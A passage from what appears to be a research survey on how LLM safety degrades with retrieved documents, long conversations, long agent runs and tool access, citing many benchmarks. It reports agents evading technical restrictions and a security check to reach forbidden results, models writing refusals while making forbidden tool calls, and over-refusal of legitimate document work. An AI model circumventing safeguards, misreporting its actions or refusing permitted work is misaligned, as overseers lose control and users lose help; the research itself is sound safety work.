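| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |

Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets were unsafe. For Llama 3 8B, the overall rate of unsafe answers with retrieval is therefore

$$0.947 \times 7.9\% + 0.053 \times 31.5\% \approx 7.5\% + 1.7\% = 9.2\%,$$

and about four-fifths of its unsafe answers followed safe documents. Gemma's low figures are misleading. On harmless questions that Wikipedia could answer, it was right only 42.5% of the time and declined 22.2%, while no other model declined more than 5%.

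Some of the unsafe answers repurposed a passage, as when a text about police use of GPS trackers became advice on evading pursuit. In others, the model added harmful details from its own training even though it was told to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that the model doesn't refuse because an instruction to synthesise sources is unlike anything in its safety training. But their comparison changes both the instruction and the documents, so it cannot show which mattered.

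Agents that run their own searches also refuse fewer harmful requests. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared five small models with and without search tools in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*. On one of their two sets of harmful requests, the refusal rate averaged 84% without retrieval, 63% with Wikipedia and about 60% with web search. Prompts telling the agents to consider safety before searching and answering raised the averages to between 70% and 75%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the drop depends little on what the agents retrieve, but later experiments that control the documents suggest that the content does matter.

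Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, used a Claude model to generate harmful questions whose answers appear in known Wikipedia articles. They tested five models on 346 of these questions and chose the documents themselves instead of using a search engine. The table shows how often, in per cent, each model gave the correct harmful answer.

| Model | No documents | Answer in documents | Same topic, no answer | Random documents |
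|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Three safety classifiers also voted on whether each response was harmful, since a wrong answer can still be harmful. Harmful responses were again most common with documents that contained the answer and least common with random documents. Documents on the same topic but without the answer clearly raised the rate of harmful responses only for Qwen, and slightly for Phi-4. In one case, Qwen's response stated that the documents lacked the information but then gave a procedure that was not in them. When the documents were random, its response stated only that the information was missing.

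Dilution cannot explain this pattern, since random documents also add harmless text. But the low rates with random documents are not good evidence of safety. Without documents, Phi-4 declined one question because the subject was dangerous. Given passages about gardening, it declined the same question because the passages did not mention the subject. A judge that only counts refusals would score the two replies the same, but the second gives no reason to expect Phi-4 to refuse once a search finds a page that covers the subject.

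### Real web pages

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) presents HarmURLBench, which contains 1,405 real web pages related to 320 harmful requests. The web is less tidy than Wikipedia, and a judge model rated each page's stance from 1 (opposes the harmful behaviour) to 5 (directly enables it). Eight open models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters then answered the requests with and without a page, and GPT-4o scored the harm in each answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7% without a page to 47.1% when the model fetched one.

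| What the model had | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| Off-topic page, fetched | 1.72 |
| Relevant page opposing the behaviour, fetched | 2.25 |
| Relevant page enabling the behaviour, fetched | 2.91 |
| All relevant pages, fetched | 2.66 |
| All relevant pages, pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
| All relevant pages, fetched before the harmful request | 2.44 |

The off-topic test kept the same harmful request and the same instruction to use the page, so neither the wording nor the extra text can account for the rise. The page's relevance made the largest difference, and how the page reached the model mattered less. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), by the same researchers, addresses the separate question of whether the model chooses to fetch a page at all.

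Even pages arguing against the behaviour made answers more harmful. Qwen 2.5 14B refused to write a bomb threat without a page, but wrote one when given a fire warden's page about evacuation and reporting. The harmful details in such answers were often absent from the page, and masking the page's subject-specific keywords restored refusal. Nawal and colleagues infer that a relevant page, whatever its stance, activates what the model already knows about the subject.

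It is unclear how general this effect is. Four of the eight models belong to the Qwen 2.5 family. With opposing pages, their average score rose by 0.70 points, compared with 0.20 for the other models, and Gemma 3 12B's score did not rise. Qwen was also the exception in the Wikipedia experiment. Among commercial models, the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet changed by less than 0.1 points, and these models still refused most of the requests, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose by 0.61. The stance comparison also uses different pages at each level, so differences in length or source may contribute.

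### Aims that the model has to infer

A user can also spread a harmful aim across several passages so that none of them states it, then ask for something that sounds neutral. Fu and colleagues tested this in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, the study whose explicit requests in padded text appeared earlier. They used 100 harmful aims in four conditions, each at three lengths:

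- **Stated:** one passage contains the whole request.
- **Two parts:** one passage might give an action without its target, and another the target.
- **Chain:** there are three passages, and each is needed to make sense of the next.
- **Deduction:** there are four passages, and the model must work out an unnamed concept that connects them.

All four conditions used the same final instruction. The table gives the percentage of responses that did not fulfil the harmful aim, averaged across 15 models.

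| Condition | No padding | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 100 | 96 | 95 |
| Two parts | 60 | 46 | 45 |
| Chain | 54 | 43 | 41 |
| Deduction | 52 | 40 | 40 |

Most of the drop occurs without any padding, so length accounts for less of it. Newer models are also affected. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 scored between 75% and 82% on the three inferred conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 42% and 58%, and Gemini 3 Pro between 11% and 17%.

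The failures often occur because the model does not recognize that the aim it has pieced together is harmful, not because it cannot follow the clues. A response counted as unsafe only if it fulfilled the original aim, which a model can hardly do without piecing that aim together. GPT-oss-20b also pieced together at least 95% of matching harmless aims at every length. Given 16,000 tokens of text, Fu and colleagues attributed 72.7% of this model's responses to a failure to recognize harm when it reasoned briefly, compared with 13.0% when it reasoned at length. More reasoning also raised the larger GPT-oss-120b's score at 64,000 tokens from 12% to 63%, but required more computation.

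Safety training designed for reasoning models helped less than its results on explicit requests suggested. Fu and colleagues compared a small reasoning model with two safety-tuned variants, SafePATH and STAR-1. The first two columns show the percentage of responses that did not fulfil the harmful aim.

| Model | Stated aims | Inferred aims | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 72.0% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
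| SafePATH variant | 100.0% | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| STAR-1 variant | 100.0% | 55.0% | 36.4% |

Both variants would have scored perfectly on a test with only explicit requests. STAR-1 gained 21 points on inferred aims, but its refusal rate on harmless prompts also rose by 35 points, so much of its gain could come from a general tendency to refuse more. The harmless prompts were short ones from XSTest, so it is unknown how often the variants would refuse harmless work on documents.

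### Innocent requests about harmful text

Refusing such work is a failure, because moderators, lawyers, doctors and historians need to read unpleasant material. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) gave two models harmless questions, such as how to evaluate chest pain, along with three, five or seven passages, some or all of which could be harmful. Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% of the questions and Qwen1.5 7B refused 4.7%. Llama refused more as the number of harmful passages grew, and it refused most often on chemistry, followed by medicine and law. The prompt told the models to use only the passages, so they may have refused some questions because the harmful passages did not contain the answer.

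The same researchers later looked for the cause inside Llama 3.1 8B, in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026). Refusals of harmful requests shared one direction in the model's activations across tasks, and removing it cut the refusal rate for those requests from 68% to 20%. Mistaken refusals to translate or analyse sensitive text had directions that varied by task and only partly overlapped with the shared one. Removing the shared direction therefore weakened proper refusals more than mistaken ones. If this holds for other models, teaching a model to translate upsetting text may not make it much more willing to analyse such text.

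Larger models also refuse to work with legitimate documents. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) examined cases in which GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek declined to repeat user-supplied Wikipedia text. The models cited reasons including length, unverifiable claims about real people, and possible defamation or breach of copyright. GPT-5 often implied that it was complying and then failed to do what the user had asked, so a search for refusal phrases would miss these replies.

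### What the right behaviour is

Researchers disagree about whether a model should carry out ordinary tasks, such as translation, on harmful text that a user supplies. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* that it should stop. They cite a code of ethics that requires professional translators to turn down material that could harm the public interest. They combined 1,357 harmful texts with nine ordinary tasks and used a moderation classifier to label what nine models produced. Translation led to harmful output in 51.2% of cases, summarising in 40.0%, and writing new posts on the text's topic in 7.1%. Averaged over all nine tasks, the rate was 38.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, 35.5% for GPT-5.2 and 4.3% for Llama 3 8B.

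By this standard, a faithful translation of a hateful text is a safety failure. But Maskey and colleagues count a refusal to translate sensitive text as an error, even when the text asks how to make a dangerous gas. A model that does well by one standard can do poorly by the other. Llama 3 8B was the safest of the nine models Chu and colleagues tested, while its close successor refused more than half of the harmless questions about contaminated passages.

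OpenAI's published rules for its models are closer to the position of Maskey and colleagues. As Zvi Mowshowitz summarises them in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a model should comply with requests to transform restricted or sensitive content that the user has supplied, unless it is sexual content involving minors. The rationale is that the user already has the text. Chu and colleagues reply that translating instructions for bullying into French makes them available to new readers. That objection is strong for working instructions, but it is weak for a summary of a threatening letter because the summary gives nobody a new ability to do harm.

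A useful distinction is between harm the model passes on and harm it adds. In experiments by Chu and colleagues, harmful translations and summaries stayed very close to the supplied text, averaging above 4.9 on a five-point scale of how fully the source supported them. With HarmURLBench, the harmful details often came from the model. A rule against adding harmful detail would forbid the bomb threat based on the fire warden's page but allow a summary of a threatening letter. It would not settle whether to translate a weapons manual, because passing that content on is itself dangerous.

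Such a rule applies to the answer rather than to alarming text in the context. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes similar training at OpenAI that judges the safety of the output and rewards helpfulness within that limit. In a controlled experiment, this training matched or exceeded refusal training on safety and made the safe answers more helpful. A model trained this way could report what an extremist leaflet argues while leaving out its operational instructions.

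Developers of the safety filters around a model must also decide whether to permit summaries of restricted material. Nawal and colleagues gave a classifier the request and the retrieved page. It blocked 86.1% of the pairs when the request was openly harmful, but only 35.0% when the same pages came with a neutral request for a summary. They treat the lower figure as a gap in detection, but under a rule that permits such summaries, the classifier should allow many of those pairs.

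## Long conversations and long agent runs

Documents and search results bring other people's text into the context. A long conversation also brings in text that the model wrote itself. If the user's messages are $u_1, u_2, \dots$ and the model's replies are $a_1, a_2, \dots$, the model draws its reply at turn $t$ from

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid u_1, a_1, \dots, u_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, u_t).$$

A long conversation includes the model's own earlier replies, which padding a prompt does not add. The model can treat an earlier reply as an example to continue, as in in-context learning, or build on a mistake in it. The user's next message also responds to that reply, so two conversations that begin identically can end up very different.

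Earlier turns can also change the right answer. A request for help with a farewell letter is ordinary from someone changing jobs, but not from someone who has spent the past hour describing despair. A model that responds to both requests in the same way has a format gap of zero, even though one of its responses is wrong. The format gap is therefore a fair measure only if the right response is the same in both formats.

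### OpenAI's reports on long chats

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that the company's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as an exchange gets longer. In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards. The post gives no failure rates and does not explain the cause.

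In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described a test of long conversations based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail in them. The company estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) describes the accompanying chart, which covers 40 turns. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as the number of earlier messages rose, while the October version was steadier. OpenAI had therefore reduced the degradation between versions, at least on its own test.

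In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* described work on risk that becomes clear only over time. The company said it had worked with mental health experts to update its policies and training so that ChatGPT would interpret a request in light of earlier warning signs. For signs spread over separate conversations, it introduced safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier messages that bear on safety. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. The system keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

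The evaluation used conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. OpenAI reported these improvements:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI does not give the starting rates or say whether the gains are relative or in percentage points. A 50% relative gain could be a rise from 20% to 30% safe responses or from 60% to 90%, so readers can see that the model improved but not how often it still fails. The gains within one conversation probably came mostly from the training, since the summaries are meant to carry information between conversations.

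In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters because a false note could make the model suspicious of a harmless request weeks later. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses written with and without the summaries. This is weak evidence that the summaries don't increase over-refusal, which the comparison didn't measure directly.

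### Tests with one message and with several

In December 2025, Anthropic published results for conversations about suicide and self-harm, with models run without their usual system prompt. The table gives the percentage of appropriate responses.

| Model | Single messages with clear risk | Conversations of several turns | Older conversations, continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2 | 56 | 36 |
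| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7 | 78 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6 | 86 | 91 |

The difference between the first two columns doesn't measure a format gap, because the tests use different cases and the longer test has stricter criteria, such as whether the model asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing. Comparing models within a column is safer. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 are less than two points apart on single messages but 30 points apart over several turns, so a developer who tested only single messages would have seen almost none of the improvement.

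For the last column, Anthropic had a newer model continue real conversations with older Claude models, which had sometimes responded badly. The company expected this to be harder because a model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. It was harder for Opus 4.1, but Opus 4.5 did well, which suggests that a model can learn to respond well even after bad earlier replies.

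Axios' *Study* (2026) describes a larger outside evaluation in which Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions, but most still helped too readily with tasks such as writing a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent. Replies increasingly urged the user to seek support while also supplying the material. A scorer that only checks for a recommendation to get help would count such a reply as safe.

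### More turns give more chances to fail

A model can fail more often in long conversations even if its safety training does not degrade at all, simply because it has more opportunities. If it fails with probability $p$ at each turn, independently of the other turns, the probability of at least one failure in $n$ turns is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If a model has a $p = 5\%$ chance of failing on each turn, independently of the other turns, the chance of at least one failure in ten turns is $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$. A report that a model fails in 5% of single-turn tests and 40% of ten-turn conversations therefore does not by itself show that the model gets worse in long conversations, because ten separate one-message chats would produce at least one failure just as often.

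To detect real degradation, researchers need the risk at each turn. Let $h_t$ be the probability that the model fails at turn $t$, given that it has not failed before. The probability of a failure by turn $n$ is then

$$1 - \prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-h_t).$$

The table compares a model whose risk stays at 5% with one whose risk starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point each turn.

| Turns | Failed at least once, constant risk | Failed at least once, rising risk |
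|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 30% |
| 10 | 40% | 63% |
| 20 | 64% | 96% |

Both columns climb steeply, but only the second involves any degradation.

The 40% figure assumes that attempts fail independently. Suppose instead that a model always fails on 5% of requests and never on the rest. Repeating one request ten times would then produce a failure in only 5% of cases, so the 40% figure would overstate how often failures occur by chance. A better baseline comes from giving the model the same requests in fresh chats, with as many attempts as the conversation allows. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates failure rates from repeated sampling, with 9,000 answers per model to 90 prompts. The expected number of failures in deployment is the failure rate times the number of requests, so a rate of one in 10,000 means about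 100 failures in a million requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses small tests to predict the worst failures among up to 1,000 times as many requests.

*The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how hard it is to tell whether a chatbot gets worse during a long conversation or just has more chances to fail. The researchers tested DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 with 50 simulated patients, for up to 20 turns each. A judge model stopped the conversation the first time the chatbot crossed a boundary, most often by promising that everything would certainly be fine. The first breach came at turn 9.21 on average when the patient followed a fixed script, and at turn 4.64 when the patient adapted to the chatbot's replies.

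A late first breach could reflect either gradual erosion or a constant risk of failure. In a conversation with no turn limit, a model with a constant 11% risk per turn would first fail around turn nine on average. The script also began with everyday matters and became more demanding, so the later messages were harder. The earlier breaches with adaptive patients do show that the kind of pressure matters as well as the number of turns.

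Scoring each turn separately avoids part of this problem. In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 810 conversations, each at most ten turns long, between nine chatbots and simulated users with psychiatric vulnerabilities. A judge model rated how concerning each reply was, and the ratings rose as conversations progressed. Longer conversations give more chances for a concerning reply, but that cannot explain a rise in the rating per turn. However, the model playing the user had instructions to probe for weaknesses, so it may have pushed harder in later turns. Some conversations also stayed at low risk throughout, and in others the risk rose and then fell.

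The best evidence that earlier context raises the risk of a single reply comes from *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), which used real conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The study gave each model up to 20 messages from an original conversation and scored its next reply. Every model did better than the original chatbots on most kinds of harmful behaviour. But for GPT-5.4, longer context was associated with more delusional behaviour and less discouragement of violence, and the content of the earlier turns did not fully account for this. Because each test scored only one reply, the result cannot be explained by the model having more chances to fail in longer conversations. However, the sample was very small, and the transcripts were chosen because something had gone wrong.

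### The influence of earlier replies

Controlled experiments on ordinary tasks show the effect of multiple turns more clearly. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 instructions, for tasks such as programming and arithmetic, into small pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one case, the user first asks how long it will take to make enough snowballs for a fight, and only later gives the number needed and the rate at which they melt.

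Across 15 models, scores fell by an average of 39% when models received an instruction in pieces over a conversation rather than all at once. The rewording did not cause the drop, because models kept 95.1% of their original performance when they received all the pieces as a list in a single message. Repeated attempts cannot explain the drop either, because they helped the models. A conversation counted as a success as soon as any answer was correct, so models had several tries in the version where they did worse.

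Laban and colleagues also ran each conversation ten times to separate ability from reliability. Performance in the best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. The models tended to answer before they had all the information, fill in the rest with assumptions, and then rely on those early answers. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) likewise attribute the drop to a mismatch between what users mean and what models assume, not to lost ability.

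In a further test on four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received the list of pieces on its own and 59.1 when the pieces arrived one at a time. Adding the same list at the end of the piecemeal conversation raised the score only to 76.6. The last message then contained everything the model needed, but the earlier conversation still lowered the score by about 14 points.

The drop in performance could come from the length of the conversation or from the model's own replies. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes in five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. All five still did worse when information arrived piece by piece, by 14 to 22 points on a 100-point scale. Replaying the users' messages with every earlier reply replaced by the word "Acknowledged" raised scores by an average of 2.7 points (95% interval 1.3 to 4.1). In a subset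 of 264 conversations, the gain was 6.9 points with the single word and 6.8 points when the word was repeated to match the length of the original reply, so the content of the replies had an effect that did not depend on their length.

That effect is small compared with the total loss, and its direction varies. Removing the earlier replies raised scores by 22 points on function-calling tasks but lowered them by 13 points on programming, perhaps because the replies contained useful draft code. On average, DeepSeek V3.2 did worse without its earlier replies. These results therefore don't support a general claim that models are misled by their own replies.

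Li and colleagues also took 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. The repeated-attempts calculation applies to this figure too, because each conversation got about six replacements and needed only one to work. When the researchers repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 71.7% had the same effect (better, worse or no change) in all three runs. Some of the improved conversations would probably have gone better on a second run even without a replacement.

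In real chats, models often need little of what they wrote earlier. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary. This cut the context to roughly an eighth, and the quality of new responses often stayed about the same or improved. About 36% of later user messages could stand alone. In one conversation, a user asked for code with one method and then for a different method, and the model carried over a setting that was wrong for the second. It wrote correct code when the old reply was removed. Deleting the user's earlier messages as well made responses much worse.

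These experiments measure performance rather than safety, but a safety constraint is often something a user states once and expects to hold, such as an instruction not to email anyone outside the company. Laban and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to the first and last turns, so a constraint from the middle of a conversation may be the easiest to lose. However, the loss need not keep growing. *Drift No More?* (2025) models drift as a random process that stays within bounds rather than a steady, inevitable decline.

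### Drift from the trained persona

Another possible cause is persona drift, in which the model moves away from its default character during a conversation. Pretraining on human writing enables a model to imitate many characters, and fine-tuning makes one of them, a helpful assistant, the default.

In *The Assistant Axis*, a study with several Anthropic researchers, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used the internal activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to measure how close each model was to its default assistant. They instructed the models to play 275 roles, such as a lawyer or a ghost, and recorded the activations as the models answered questions. The axis $v$ is the average activation for the default assistant minus the average for the roles. The projection of a reply's activations onto $v$ is higher when the model is closer to its default.

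The researchers then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. No one in these conversations was trying to defeat the models' safeguards. The models stayed close to the default during coding and writing tasks, but moved away from it when a user discussed emotional problems as if in therapy or pressed them about their own awareness.

The measurements suggest that the model's position on the axis depended mainly on what the user had just asked, rather than shifting gradually as the conversation went on. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. In one conversation, Qwen began in the role of an information broker and gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, it had returned to the default range,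 and it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. Earlier turns can still matter indirectly, because the latest message depends on the conversation that led to it.

The researchers asked for a role in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second. Models that were farther from their default assistant persona after the first turn tended to give more harmful answers, but the correlation was moderate ($|r|$ between 0.39 and 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers.

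As a remedy, Lu and colleagues propose activation capping, which keeps the model from moving too far along the axis. At each chosen layer, the software changes the activation $h$ to

$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0),$$

where $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the position on the axis and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose $v$ has length one and $\tau$ is 10. An activation at 12 stays as it is, while an activation at 6 moves up to 10. The model can therefore vary freely as long as it stays near its default.

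In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without reducing overall performance on four tests of ability. That figure comes from attacks in which a prompt told the model to play a harmful character, not from long conversations. It may also be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the layers and the threshold by their results on the same tests. For long conversations, they offer case studies in which they replayed the user's messages with capping switched on. The models stopped encouraging delusions and isolation and suggested contact with other people. None of the three models was a frontier model or used reasoning, so it is unclear how well capping would work in current products.

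### Agents that keep working

Long agent runs have these problems too, and the model can also take actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. During limited internal use, the model behaved in ways that existing evaluations had not detected, and OpenAI paused access to it.

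In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark and was told to post its results only to an internal channel, but it followed the benchmark's own instructions to submit them publicly. Technical restrictions should have prevented this, but the model spent about an hour looking for a way around them and found one, whereas earlier models had given up. In another case, a security check blocked the model from using a credential to reach other systems' private solutions, and the model found a way to evade it. Individual steps could look acceptable even though the whole sequence was not.

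OpenAI writes that persistence gives a model "more opportunities to take unwanted actions". This resembles the calculation with ten tries, but an agent's attempts are not independent. A failed attempt leaves an error message in the context that the agent can use to choose a better approach. The risk per attempt may therefore rise during a run, even if the model's willingness to cross a boundary stays the same. A short evaluation would stop before the successful attempt and record no problem.

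OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. It trained them for this ability at the length where the failure occurred, which produced a model that "remained aligned through longer rollouts" (complete runs of the model on a task). OpenAI does not report how long the runs were or how large the improvement was.

OpenAI also built new evaluations from the incidents, and reports that improvements on them led to safer behaviour in actual use. It gave users better ways to inspect what the model had done, and added a monitor that reads the whole run instead of judging each action alone. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, but it has to process a long context, where many of the safety classifiers described earlier missed harmful text.

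To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company rated all the missed ones as low severity. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out. The model did not always misbehave again in the replays, so the comparison is less exact. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since adjusted it to interrupt users less often.

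OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks. It had changed the training, the monitoring and the user controls together, so it is unclear from this record how much of the improvement came from the model itself.

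## Refusal when the model can call tools

A tool call takes effect as soon as the software executes it, so an agent can cross a boundary at any step, including the first. An agent refuses only if it doesn't make the call, and what it writes may not match what it does. For example, it can write a refusal and still make the call.

### The same model as chatbot and browser agent

Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) gave an early demonstration in *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, using models from 2024. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they paired a chat request with a version for a browser agent, a model that operates a web browser. They changed the wording as little as they could while adding the details an agent needs. For example, a request for an email persuading someone to share their social security number became an instruction to write such an email to a named person at a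 given address. In 77 cases, the agent worked on imitation websites, including copies of Gmail and Twitter.

When asked directly, GPT-4o attempted 12% of the behaviours as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent. When people rewrote the requests to get past refusals, the GPT-4o agent attempted 98 of the 100 behaviours, and the o1-preview agent attempted 63. With direct requests, other models changed less between chatbot and agent. Claude 3 Opus rose from 2% to 11%, and Llama 3.1 fell from 23% to 10%. These rates don't show whether Llama refused more often as an agent or just had trouble operating the browser.

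The 62-point rise for GPT-4o cannot be attributed to tools alone, because the chatbot and the agent differed in other ways, including the system prompt, the web pages in the context, the wording of the request and, as with the payroll email, the harm itself.

### A refusal in words and a forbidden call

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, looked for runs in which a model's words and actions disagreed. In February 2026 they tested six frontier models in six regulated fields, including finance, law and pharmaceuticals. They scored 17,420 runs, 13,533 with a forbidden request and 3,887 with a permitted one. Most of the forbidden scenarios used a known trick, such as telling the model to play a character who ignores the rules. The tools were simulated and returned invented records with planted personal data.

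Every request appeared with each of three system prompts. The neutral prompt told the model to use the available tools to help the user. The safety prompt added an instruction to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool, and the encouraging prompt told the model to call tools first and proactively. The table gives the percentage of forbidden requests on which the model made no forbidden call.

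| Model | Neutral | Safety | Encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 |

Changing the wording of the system prompt moved these rates by 21 points for Claude and 57 for GPT-5.2, with the other models in between. A developer who tested GPT-5.2 with only one of the three prompts would have learned little about how it behaves with the other two.

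Even with the safety prompt, models refused in writing while also making a forbidden call in 219 runs, about 5% of the runs with that prompt. All six models did this at least once. The worst result came from GPT-5.2 with the encouraging prompt, where 211 of 266 written refusals (79%) came with a forbidden call.

Some of these cases are more serious than others. Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the text after the last tool call, so a model could look up a record, read it and then decline to pass it on. By their definition, the final reply in such a case contained none of the planted personal data. They argue that the query is already a violation because it reaches the data source immediately. That argument is strong for a tool that exports records or moves money, but weaker for a lookup whose result the model never passes on.

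It is also unclear how much of Claude's lead reflects better judgement. With the neutral prompt, Claude made no tool calls in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude mostly avoided tools rather than choosing its calls more carefully. But a model that properly refuses a forbidden request also makes no call, so excluding runs without calls also excludes successful refusals. The share of permitted requests that Claude completed would help to distinguish caution from reluctance to use tools. Reluctance better explains DeepSeek's odd improvement with the encouraging prompt, because its share of runs without calls rose from 7% to 35% and the improvement largely disappeared among runs with at least one call.

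The paper attributes the disagreement to models generating text and tool calls through partly separate processes, with safety training mainly shaping the text. In some runs, GPT-5.2 wrote "[REDACTED]" in its reply while putting the real values into a tool call's arguments. The processes cannot be entirely separate, however, because the safety prompt, a plain-text instruction, raised the rate of runs without forbidden calls by 15 to 42 points.

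Software that blocked forbidden calls had no measurable effect on how often the models attempted them, though the test could have missed an effect smaller than about 10 percentage points. With the neutral prompt, blocking reduced the share of runs that leaked personal data by 6 to 31 points, depending on the model. Since the models had tools in every run, the experiment does not show how they would have answered the same requests in an ordinary chat.

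### Tool definitions and the instruction to call

Yu (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, compared two models with and without tools in 1,500 simulated financial scenarios, keeping the prompts and rules the same. Neither model broke a rule when it could only write text, but with tools, violation rates reached up to 85%. A model that can only write has fewer ways to break a rule about transactions, so some of this increase may come from opportunity alone.

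Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, point out that Yu's design lacks a condition where the model can see tools but has to answer in prose. They added one in September 2026, using the harmful tasks from AgentHarm and eight open-weight models with reasoning switched off where possible. The text of each task stayed the same while the context changed in steps:

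- **Chat:** the system prompt describes a helpful assistant, and the model has to answer in prose.
- **Agent framing:** the system prompt describes an autonomous assistant that should act through tools, but the context contains no tool definitions.
- **Tools visible:** the context also defines the tools that the harmful task needs, along with seven general ones, but the model still has to answer in prose.
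- **Call requested:** the model has the tools it needs and an instruction to carry out the task by calling them.

The table gives refusal rates in per cent, averaged over three wordings of the final instruction.

| Model | Chat | Agent framing | Tools visible | Call requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
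| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 85.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
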